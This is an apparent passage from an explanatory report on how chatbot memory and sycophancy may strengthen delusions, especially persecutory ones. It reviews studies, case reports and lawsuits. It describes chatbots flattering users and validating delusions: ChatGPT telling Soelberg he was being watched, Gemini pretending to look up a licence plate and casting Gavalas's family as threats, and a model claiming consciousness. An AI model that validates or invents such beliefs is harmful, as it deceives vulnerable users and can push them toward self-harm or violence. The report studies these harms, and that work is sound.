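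Thought insertion may also be rare among people harmed by chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, of which 102 involved delusions and only 6 hallucinations. If inserted thoughts are closely related to hallucinated voices, as the inner-speech theory holds, they are probably uncommon too. But almost half of the reports were second-hand, and these may have missed inserted thoughts because a relative can't observe what someone's thoughts feel like.

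Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto, is the chatbot user whose words sound most like thought insertion. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that he told CBC News ChatGPT had "insidiously crept" into his mind. His own essay, *Surviving AI Psychosis*, describes something different. From September 2024, he used ChatGPT to develop a moral theory for humans and AI, and over the following months came to feel brilliant, chosen and essential to humanity's survival. In December, he began to feel that the CIA, the Chinese Communist Party and a superintelligent AI were watching him, and he spent about three weeks in hospital.

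Tan writes that the content of his delusions, including the idea that he was living in a simulation, came directly from the conversations. But he describes these as ideas he had built together with ChatGPT and embraced. This is closer to what *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) calls a "distributed delusion", a false belief that develops through the exchange between a person and an AI system rather than simply passing from one to the other. Tan lists other possible triggers, including several nights without sleep, a cannabis edible, upcoming exams and a similar but milder earlier breakdown.

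He does not mention inserted thoughts or ChatGPT's memory in his essay. ChatGPT could already store saved memories during those months, so it may have carried some of his theory from one session to the next. It could not draw on all of his past conversations until four months after he went into hospital.

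## How a saved suspicion can return and grow stronger

Saved memories could carry a suspicion from one session to the next, as they may have done with parts of Anthony Tan's theory.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot in May, "My neighbour is filming me through the bathroom window. How do I frost the glass?" The chatbot explains how, and the system saves "User's neighbour is filming him". In July, he starts a new session and asks for help writing the neighbour a polite note about the bins. The system adds the saved memory to the context, and the chatbot answers, "Keep it brief, and don't mention when you'll be away, since he has been filming you."

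The man was only fairly sure in May. Now he thinks, "Even the chatbot says so." He tells the chatbot that the neighbour has bought a second camera, and the system saves that too.

Unlike the woman in the restaurant example, he remembers telling the chatbot about this. But he mistakes its answer for a second opinion when it only repeats his own.

For this loop to work, the system has to save the suspicion as a fact and bring it back in a later session. The model then has to write an answer that treats the suspicion as true, and that answer has to make the man more convinced. Most of the research concerns the last two steps.

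### Counting the same evidence twice

The chatbot's advice in July came from the saved memory, so it would have been the same if the neighbour had never owned a camera. By Bayes' rule, the advice should not change how strongly the man holds his belief.

Suppose instead that he treats the chatbot as an independent witness, and thinks it is three times as likely to mention filming if the filming is real than if it isn't. Each mention then triples his odds. Starting at 20%, he would reach 43% after one mention, 69% after two and 87% after three. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could become far more confident without learning anything new. The same thing can happen to a person who starts a rumour and later hears it from a stranger.

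The way chatbots write makes this mistake easier. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people decide how far to believe a speaker partly by how confident the speaker sounds. A chatbot often sounds confident whether or not it is right. The man could easily assume it had some reason besides his own message for mentioning the filming.

### From a suspicion to a saved memory

None of the studies below measured how often a system saves a suspicion as a fact, so the first link is an inference. The closest evidence is Dash and colleagues' finding that most of ChatGPT's saved memories matched what users had said. They checked the memories only against users' conversations, so "User's neighbour is filming him" would count as accurate if the user had said it, even if it were false.

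A system that faithfully records what people say may store a delusion without any sign of doubt, because people with delusions tend to state them as fact. Someone with a passing worry might type "I sometimes wonder if my neighbour is filming me", which gives the system a reason to save it as a worry, while someone with a delusion is more likely to type "He's filming me."

The second link depends on the product. A system that adds every saved memory to the context will include the note about the neighbour even when the man asks for a soup recipe. One that searches by meaning is more likely to retrieve the note when he asks about his windows or his privacy.

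Dohnány and colleagues also raise the possibility that retrieval systems could learn to favor memories that support a user's beliefs. This could happen if developers trained the systems on people's preferences, because people tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe. If the man had once mentioned that the "camera" turned out to be a bird feeder, the system might not retrieve that memory.

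### Profiles that make models more agreeable

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information about a user makes a model more likely to take that user's side. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student had one long conversation, with an average of 90 messages sent per student. The researchers then used a language model to condense each conversation into a memory profile.

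Next, they gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, where members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's conversation, and with a student's memory profile.

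| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in 30% of answers without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one. The dilemmas weren't about the students' own lives, so the profiles can't have contained a good reason for the change.

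The researchers supplied each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suggest that such instructions may make models more agreeable than the information about the user does. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user, with Llama 4 Scout rising by 15 points. GPT-4o graded the answers, and it matched the majority view of three human raters about 82% of the time in a sample of 300.

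In its advice about the bins, the chatbot adopts the man's view of the situation, which Jain and colleagues call perspective sycophancy. This is subtler than praising him or taking his side in a quarrel. To test for it, the researchers had two models explain political issues, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views.

Adding a student's conversation made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could infer the student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing. A saved memory about the neighbour would leave the model very little to infer. This is only a loose comparison with paranoia, because a political opinion is not a delusion and this part of the study didn't use memory profiles.

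### Matched and mismatched profiles

Agreeing with a user is often appropriate, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that a model should have corrected or questioned. They generated 3,298 messages to suit 953 invented people and gave the messages to 14 models with various kinds of background information.

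In one condition, the model first saw a one-paragraph profile of the invented person who was supposedly writing. This matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A mismatched profile, which described somebody else, made little difference, so the effect seems to depend on the profile fitting the message.

All 14 models became more agreeable with a matched profile. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

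The researchers also added conversations of roughly 24,000 words. Personal conversations raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they belonged to a different invented person. Conversations of the same length about science, mathematics and coding lowered it slightly. Placing a long conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's own effect to about 4 points if the conversation was technical and 2 points if it was personal.

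A user may start a new session to get away from an unhelpful conversation. If the product puts the user profile near the start of the context, little text separates the profile from the first question. The profile may then influence the answer most just when the user expects a fresh start.

The invented people also varied in how open they seemed to disagreement. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from the least open people and 14% from the most open. A man who writes "Don't tell me I'm imagining it" may therefore be less likely to get a sceptical answer than one who asks "Could I be wrong about this?" The models may be least likely to challenge people with delusions, who hold their beliefs with fixed conviction and most need a sceptical answer.

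The average increase is much smaller than the largest ones Jain and colleagues found. The two teams counted different things, and the instruction to personalise may explain part of the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used clear, accurate profiles of invented people, and they describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often real products behave this way.

### Five models and one long delusion

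Neither of those studies focused on delusions. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) examined how models respond to a user whose delusion has developed over a long time, and whether the earlier conversation makes the models' answers better or worse.

In September 2025, a researcher logged in to ChatGPT and played the part of Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man. The conversation with GPT-5 Instant lasted 116 turns and roughly 22,000 words. Lee began with philosophical speculation and came to believe that reality was a computer simulation he could edit. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence for the simulation.

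The researchers then tested five models with none of this history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. They presented the earlier replies to each model as its own. In each test, the model answered one new message from Lee. Every model received twelve of these messages at all three history lengths and four more with the full history only, which produced 200 answers.

Human raters scored 195 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated each behaviour from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). The risk score averages four behaviours: accepting the delusion as true, adding to it, advising Lee on how to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score averages four others: challenging the delusion, showing concern for Lee, directing him to outside help, and calming the conversation down.

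| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

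GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier answers as the history grew, while Grok's answers were already risky without any history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by contrast, intervened more once they had seen some of the conversation. A delusional history doesn't have to make a model's answers worse, because the model can treat it as a sign that the user is unwell.

In one of the twelve messages, Lee said that the chatbot's replies were arriving in his mind before he looked at the screen, an experience very close to thought insertion. Without any history, Gemini denied having sent them. With the full history, it answered, "I can confirm it." GPT-5.2, given the same history, used it to question what was happening. It quoted Lee's earlier remark that the chatbot was the only thing he was still certain of, and called this a red flag for over-reliance.

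The most harmful answers didn't always contain flattery, and praise was fairly low in all five models. Nicholls and colleagues consider the most insidious cases to be those where the model based its next reply on the delusion without ever saying it agreed. The advice about the bins works the same way. The man asked how to word a note, so he may not notice that the answer also assumed his neighbour was filming him.

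Gemini often tried to protect Lee without questioning his belief. After 50 turns, for example, it urged him to keep taking his medication, but said this would help him catalogue glitches in the simulation. A chatbot could similarly advise the man to keep his curtains closed. This cautious-sounding advice accepts that someone is filming him. In Freeman's model, closing the curtains is also a safety-seeking behaviour, which would stop him from discovering that nobody is there.

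Lee's delusion was mainly grandiose, but Gemini added a persecutory element. When he asked it for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, it refused and warned that they might try to medicate him or lock him down. It added, "It would threaten us." If a real user later repeated such a warning in his own words, a memory system could save it as a fact about his family, even though the idea came from the chatbot.

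The study has limits even as a test of models. The longer histories were also more extreme, so the results can't separate the effect of length from that of content. The models gave only one answer to each message at each level, though the answers were mostly consistent when the researchers repeated two of the tests five times. A single rater scored 135 of the answers, but three raters agreed well on the 40 they all scored.

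### A simulated quarrel over lunch

Those studies examine only the chatbot's answers. It is harder to find out whether an answer then strengthens someone's belief, because researchers can't ethically encourage a vulnerable person's delusion.

Dohnány and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the user as well. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee and another played the chatbot. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the employee saying, "I noticed my team didn't invite me to lunch yesterday." The employee then wondered whether the team had done it on purpose.

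The researchers gave the simulated employees different levels of paranoia and gave the chatbot six personas, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran 30 combinations ten times each, for 300 conversations. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

A more paranoid message from either the employee or the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficient was 0.45 for the employee's influence on the chatbot and 0.37 for the chatbot's influence on the employee. The analysis controlled for how paranoid each had already been, so the result doesn't just reflect a paranoid employee staying paranoid.

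This is the only one of the five studies to focus on suspicion of other people, but it is weak evidence about how human users react. A language model playing an anxious employee may match the tone of the conversation because that is a plausible way to continue the text. Some of the chatbots also had instructions to reinforce paranoia, so it is unsurprising that they did. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users can show little about how people think, and present the results as groundwork for controlled tests.

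Dohnány and colleagues discuss persistent memory in their wider account, though their simulation doesn't include it. They expect external memory to give future chatbots more information about their users, and they think such systems could lead more people to see chatbots as companions. They also suggest that people who trust a chatbot as a companion may find it harder to tell when to doubt it.

### Four ways a delusion keeps going

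*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines 390,447 messages from chat histories donated by 19 people. Most of the donors came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model classified 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

They then built a statistical model in which each delusional message gives later messages a push in the same direction. The push fades as the conversation continues, but if another delusional message arrives before it has gone, the two add up. There are four pathways:

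- **Mirroring** is the user's influence on the chatbot. The man says that his neighbour is filming him, and the chatbot repeats it.
- **Reinforcement** is the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot mentions the filming, and the man becomes more likely to bring it up again.
- **Entrenchment** is the user's influence on himself. Having described the camera once, he keeps returning to it.
- **Self-consistency** is the chatbot's influence on itself. Having accepted that there is a camera, it continues to write as though there is one.

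The table shows how strong a message's influence was, how quickly it faded and how much influence had typically built up. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced side sends before a message's influence halves. The first and last columns use log-odds, where 0 means no influence and 1.09 means the odds of a delusional message roughly triple.

| Pathway | Strength of one push | Half-life in messages | Average accumulated influence |
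|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Entrenchment | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Self-consistency | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user had the strongest single influence on the chatbot. When a user expressed a delusion, the chatbot was very likely to express one too, but this effect faded almost at once. After five more chatbot messages, less than a thousandth of it remained, compared with about a quarter of the effect of the chatbot's own earlier message.

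Self-consistency had the largest accumulated influence because its effects lasted long enough to add up. Each delusional statement had about as strong an effect as in entrenchment, and the effect faded at about the same rate. But the chatbots expressed delusions more often than the users did, so each new effect was more likely to begin before earlier ones had faded. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, self-consistency had multiplied the odds of a delusional statement by more than seven.

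A chatbot's earlier replies are part of its context, and the model tends to stay consistent with them. This is usually helpful, but it can also keep a delusion going after the user has moved on to something else.

The researchers also tested whether the chatbots influenced the users. When they removed reinforcement from the statistical model, it fitted the conversations much less well (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, 3 degrees of freedom). The chatbots' messages therefore helped predict what users would say next, even after allowing for what the users had already said. This is the best evidence for the last link in the loop, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the change. A user who was sleeping less each night could have become more delusional from lack of sleep, and the chatbot's messages could have simply reflected that change.

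The labels were also imperfect. For about a third of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional, most human raters disagreed. The labels recorded what people wrote, which may differ from how firmly they believed it. All 19 people had been through serious delusional episodes, often involving beliefs that chatbots were conscious or grandiose scientific theories, so the figures may not apply to ordinary users or to people who fear their neighbours.

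Without persistent memory, a new session starts without the chatbot's earlier replies in its context, which should interrupt self-consistency. Products that search old conversations could restart it by bringing those replies back, though the study didn't examine memory. The study could detect self-consistency lasting up to 17 of the chatbot's messages, which is a long time within a conversation but provides little evidence about a gap from May to July.

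### A pasted history and a saved memory

Jain, Bhattacharjee, Nicholls and their colleagues put the background information directly into the context, so they didn't test whether a commercial product would have saved or retrieved it. Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because developers can't access the memory features of commercial chatbots through the usual programming tools. A real system might never save the remark about the neighbour, or might save it and rarely retrieve it. It could also have years of remarks to draw on, whereas the students' profiles covered only two weeks.

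A saved memory is also much shorter than the history that Nicholls and colleagues used. By the time Claude and GPT-5.2 intervened most strongly, they had 50 turns of conversation in which Lee was visibly getting worse. A memory such as "User's neighbour is filming him" contains no such warning signs. Without any history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's delusions as philosophy or metaphor, so it might also take a one-line memory at face value. But one line also lacks the elaborate story that seems to have led GPT-4o and Gemini to go along with the delusions, so those models might do better with a memory than with the full conversation.

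Persecutory beliefs pose a different problem from Lee's. A model can reject the claim that a man is editing reality without any information about his life, but it can't determine whether a particular neighbour has a camera, and some neighbours do film each other. A model that is very good at challenging grandiose delusions could therefore still accept the man's story about his neighbour, and a single session might contain no good reason to doubt him.

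Researchers could test much of the loop without involving patients. They could open accounts with several chatbots, mention the suspicion about the neighbour once in each, wait a few weeks and then ask for help with the note about the bins. They could count how many systems had saved the suspicion as a fact and how many answers treated it as true. Only the effect on the user would need a different kind of study.

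### Newer models, older memories

Nicholls and colleagues ran their tests in December 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. OpenAI retired one of the tested models, GPT-4o, in 2026. The version tested was the original from May 2024, not the more flattering update that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2025. The scores are therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how any current chatbot will behave.

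Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Gemini 3 Pro came out 18 months after the version of GPT-4o in the study, but the two had similar risk scores. Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of Gemini 3 Pro and scored far better.

Replacing a model also doesn't necessarily remove what an earlier one helped to create. Nicholls and colleagues point out that users can continue a conversation after an update, so a safer model's context can include its predecessor's mistakes. Saved memories could have the same effect. If the man first mentioned his neighbour when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a much more careful model could still have "User's neighbour is filming him" in its context when it next answers him.

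## What case reports, chat logs and lawsuits show

None of the best-documented cases shows the full sequence of a chatbot saving someone's suspicion, bringing it up again weeks later and leaving the person more convinced. No one in these cases is known to have felt watched because a chatbot recalled something. Some cases come close, and the table compares them on the same points. Several of its entries rest on allegations in lawsuits.

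| Case | Was memory on? | Was the belief persecutory? | Did the person mention a recall? | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | Yes, by his account | Not mainly | Yes, and it shocked him | He already wondered whether AI was conscious |
| Two wives, described by a husband | Probably, but unconfirmed | No, it was spiritual | No, the husbands noticed the date | A more flattering model |
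| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Saved memories apparently were | Yes | Not in published reports | Years of mental health problems and drinking |
| Jane Doe's former boyfriend | Not known | Yes, along with grandiose beliefs | Not directly | An existing mental health crisis |
| Jonathan Gavalas | Yes, according to his family's lawyer | Yes, along with romantic beliefs | Not in published reports | A divorce and a new voice feature |
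| Ms A | Not reported | Yes, in her second episode | Not reported | Lack of sleep and stimulant medication |

### James and the chatbot that remembered

James works in technology and lives in upstate New York with his wife and children. He asked reporters to use only his middle name. The original account of his case is Gold's 2025 CNN report, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*.

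In May 2025, he began long conversations with ChatGPT about the nature and future of AI. He believed it could continue from their earlier chats only if he gave it files of them. He had already considered that an AI might be sentient when, around June, ChatGPT shocked him by referring to those chats without any files. "And that's when I was like, I need to get you out of here," he told Gold.

He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement, where he planned to house the chatbot once he had freed it. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and ChatGPT praised this as a "disarming" choice.

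Like the woman in the restaurant example, James couldn't explain how the chatbot recalled what it did. But he was fond of the chatbot and took its memory as a sign that it was alive, whereas an anxious person might have taken it as a sign of spying. His case is the best real-life evidence that an unexplained recall can push someone towards a delusion, though his delusion wasn't paranoid.

It did have a slight persecutory side, though he thought the danger was to the chatbot, not to him. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), an NPR story, he kept the project secret from OpenAI because "if they found out, they could shut it down".

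James had no history of psychosis, though he took a low dose of an antidepressant. He now thinks an earlier conversation about sentient AI led ChatGPT to role-play without his realising it. That could have produced the delusion without ChatGPT recalling personal details, and his conversations also went on for hours at a time. The episode lasted nine weeks and ended when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who had gone through something very similar.

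### Families who noticed the date

Harrison Dupré spoke to a man whose former wife believes she discovered powerful spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. This man had been in touch with another who was losing his wife to a similar belief. When the first man mentioned the date of the April 2025 memory update, the second replied, "Oh my God, that aligns perfectly."

The husbands' accounts are weak evidence about the role of memory, because both men were looking back for an explanation and neither is quoted describing anything specific that ChatGPT recalled. The wives, who might know what it recalled, give no account of their own.

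Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, had told ChatGPT about growing up in an abusive religious community. He told Harrison Dupré that during an obsession with the chatbot that lasted about six months, it took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He felt manipulated and could think of no explanation "other than the long-term memory".

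His complaint is close to a persecutory belief, since he felt that something had been influencing him. But he added that ChatGPT "does not have agency", so he wasn't accusing it of intending to harm him. He also knew where the details had come from, because he remembered giving them to it.

### The killing in Greenwich

Stein-Erik Soelberg's case shows the clearest persecutory beliefs of those with evidence of chatbot memory. In August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, discovered that Soelberg, 56, had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in the house they shared. For The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025), reporters reviewed nearly 23 hours of videos he had posted, many showing his conversations with ChatGPT.

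Soelberg feared that an unnamed group was plotting against him and using technology to gather data about him. When he asked for help finding signs that someone had tapped his phone, ChatGPT told him, "You're right to feel like you're being watched." When he said that his mother and her friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT said it believed him.

He also suspected the printer he shared with his mother, because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT advised him to unplug it, move it to another room and write down how she reacted. It also suggested that she had got angry at him for switching it off the way someone "protecting a surveillance asset" would. The test was unlikely to clear her of suspicion, because most people would be annoyed to find their printer unplugged.

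The *Journal* concluded that Soelberg appeared to have used ChatGPT's memory, and that this kept the chatbot immersed in the same delusional story across conversations. Its evidence was a screen capture that seems to show his saved memories. But the only memory the article describes is about "Bobby Zenith", the persona he had given the chatbot, who wore a backward baseball cap and had a warm smile. The reporters didn't have his full chat history and couldn't tell whether ChatGPT could also refer to all his past conversations.

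It is therefore unknown whether ChatGPT ever saved a note such as "User's mother is spying on him", which the loop would require. His complete account data could probably settle this.

The published chats contain no sign that recall frightened him. He treated ChatGPT as a friend, and it told him he had created a companion: "One that remembers you. One that witnesses you." If memory contributed to his suspicions, it more likely helped preserve them than start them.

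He had also been unwell for years. Police records going back to 2018 describe heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. In December 2024, four months before ChatGPT could refer to all past chats, he told an old friend that he had a "connection to the divine".

The killing led to two lawsuits. Fortune (2025) reports that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and its complaint mentions ChatGPT's memory. According to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a summary by the estate's lawyers, ChatGPT used its "memory" to build on Soelberg's thoughts and feelings over time, while its sycophancy validated them. The lawyers also quote a mock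 clinical report that ChatGPT wrote about him: "He believes he is being watched. He is."

OpenAI told the *Journal* that it was deeply saddened and that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. The reporters found that ChatGPT did suggest contacting the emergency services in a conversation about the supposed poisoning. That was sensible advice for someone who had been poisoned, but it gave Soelberg no reason to doubt that he had been.

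In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the Soelberg estate's case while the state case went ahead, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. The judge doubted that the state case, which concerns the killing, would resolve everything in the federal case, which concerns the suicide. The judge did not address whether ChatGPT, or its memory, contributed to either death.

### Helicopters and a licence plate

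Two other lawsuits describe men who came to believe that powerful people were watching them. Both lawsuits allege that the delusion began with a much more flattering idea.

The first case comes from a woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 over the behaviour of her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that months of heavy ChatGPT use convinced him he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. When the medical industry ignored him, ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had attracted "powerful forces" and that helicopters near his home were watching him. The complaint alleges that he then stalked and threatened her. Police later arrested him over bomb threats and assault, and he was judged unfit to stand trial.

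Doe has not seen the user's chats with ChatGPT, so her lawyers relied on his emails, the documents he made with it, and changes in his behaviour. One email, from July 2025, may hint that ChatGPT remembered earlier chats. He wrote that it "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" but now accepted his findings and rated him "a level 10 in sanity". He credited the change to "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input".

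A change like this could come from persistent memory filling the context with his claims, from a more agreeable model, or from a question worded to get the answer he wanted. He took the change as proof that he had persuaded a sceptic, much as the man in the neighbour example mistook his own suspicion for a second opinion.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI, in its response, said it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's answers "in sensitive moments" with help from clinicians.

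The second lawsuit concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida who began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 and took his own life that October. His father's complaint, as described in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), alleges that Gemini presented itself as Gavalas's romantic partner, drew him into secret missions and told him that his father was a foreign asset. When he sent it a photo of a car's licence plate, it pretended to look up the number and replied, "It is them. They have followed you home."

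The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, blames memory more directly than anyone in the other cases. In AFP's *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide*, he says the chats "went haywire" exactly when Gemini gained persistent memory and more sophisticated dialogue. According to Chow, Google made Gemini's memory automatic that month.

But Gavalas had switched on several new features within days of each other. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that the family says the tone changed when he first used Gemini Live, a voice feature. Chow says it is designed to detect emotion in a user's voice and respond in kind. If he started using Gemini Live in those same few days, the timing can't show which feature mattered.

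The licence plate exchange didn't need memory either, because Gavalas supplied the photo himself. But Gemini connected the car with an earlier "Miami operation". It could have taken that detail from a saved memory or from earlier in the same conversation.

Gavalas was also going through a difficult divorce and faced a domestic violence charge. Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini had said it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint alleges that when Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini said no.

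Lawsuits like these are useful because they can make private chats public, but the lawyers choose which parts to quote. They also have a reason to emphasise memory, because someone who sues over a defective product has to point to a design choice, and persistent memory is an obvious one. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, for example, describes a complaint that lists persistent memory alongside humanlike empathy and sycophancy.

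### A patient who thought ChatGPT was phishing her

Doctors can examine a patient and ask about sleep, medication and family history, usually more thoroughly than reporters or lawyers can. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms A. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself.

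ChatGPT told one woman that it could never replace her dead brother. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and said, "You're not crazy." Several hours later, she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication.

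Three months later, after another period of little sleep, the belief about her brother returned. She also thought that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Phishing means tricking people into giving away private information, so this was a persecutory belief about the chatbot itself. Recall could plausibly encourage such a belief, because someone who hears private details from a chatbot might well wonder how it got them.

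However, Pierre and colleagues don't report that Ms A made this connection, or say whether ChatGPT's memory was on. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted methylphenidate, a stimulant she took for ADHD. The researchers say her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. By then she was using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

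The case also suggests that explaining how chatbots work has limits. Ms A had worked with language models and understood them well, and James also worked in technology. Knowing about a memory feature helps only if the user thinks of it in time, and someone who hasn't slept for two nights may well not.

### What Danish psychiatrists wrote down

Olsen and colleagues searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed them, including 11 whose delusions may have got worse.

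That is about seven patients in 10,000 with possible harm, and two in 10,000 with worsened delusions. Both figures are probably too low, because staff could only record what they had heard about, and few would have routinely asked patients about chatbots. But a patient's delusions can worsen during chatbot use without the chatbot being the cause. It is also unclear from the totals how many of the 11 patients had persecutory delusions, or whether memory played any part.

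### Rituals to keep a chatbot's memory alive

Chat histories show what people and chatbots wrote at the time, so they don't depend on anyone's recollection. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The messages came from 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. *The Dynamics of Delusion* appears to draw on largely the same chats.

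The researchers read through the histories and noted the main themes in each. One person could have several.

| Theme | People (out of 19) |
|---|---|
| New pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel | 9 |
| Discussions of AI sentience | 9 |
| Verbal or behavioural rituals | 6 |
| A feeling of having supernatural powers | 4 |
| A feeling of being watched | 3 |
| A need to tell the authorities about a discovery | 2 |

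In some of the rituals, users wrote coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's memory into a new session, then checked whether the chatbot that answered was the same one. One user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into several conversations and kept refining it. According to the chatbot's output, this had caused "emergent behavior".

These users worried that the chatbot would remember too little. They feared that a company would erase a being they loved and believed was conscious, and Moore and colleagues thought this fear fuelled delusions about AI developers. One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that its employees had to die. The same user felt watched and later died by suicide.

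A chatbot's forgetting can also contribute to a persecutory belief, at least in someone who already thinks the chatbot is alive. If a company switched off memory to protect users, the change might frighten a few of them. Some might also restore the memory by hand, as these users did, and what they pasted in would not appear on any settings page.

The histories contain 4,761 conversations, or about 250 per person, and half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages. The delusions must therefore often have continued from one conversation to the next. Persistent memory could explain this, but so could users pasting in text or explaining everything again. Moore and colleagues didn't try to separate these possibilities.

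### Where persecution fits in

Three of the 19 people (16%) felt watched. Many of the 19 came from a support group and some had already appeared in the news, so they were not a random sample of people with AI-associated delusions. Even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 40%.

Morrin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of media cases, where the main themes were spiritual missions, conscious machines and romance rather than persecution.

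Persecutory beliefs often accompany these themes, though. Doe's former boyfriend allegedly believed he had found a cure before he believed helicopters were watching him. Gavalas had a secret romance with an AI before federal agents supposedly parked outside his house, and Anthony Tan felt essential to humanity's survival before he felt that the CIA was watching him. This order makes some sense, because someone who thinks they have made a trillion-dollar discovery might reasonably expect others to try to steal or suppress it.

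This suggests that memory could also lead to paranoia indirectly. Even if a chatbot never saved a suspicion, a saved memory such as "User has discovered a cure for sleep apnoea" could sustain the user's grandiose belief until they started looking for enemies. The cases are compatible with this idea, but none tests it.

Persecutory beliefs, the ones most relevant to memory and surveillance, may also be more common than these collections suggest. A person who thinks a chatbot is spying on them has good reason to stop using it and delete everything, and is unlikely to donate their chats to a university or talk to a reporter. People who fell in love with a chatbot, by contrast, often kept all their chats.

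### The 0.07% estimate

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Michigan Public reports that this would be about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, and that NPR could not independently verify the figure.

This figure is based on signs of mania or psychosis in what people type, not on diagnoses, and a novelist's draft of a paranoid character's diary might contain the same signs. It also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill, because any group of 800 million people will include many who have mania or psychosis for other reasons.

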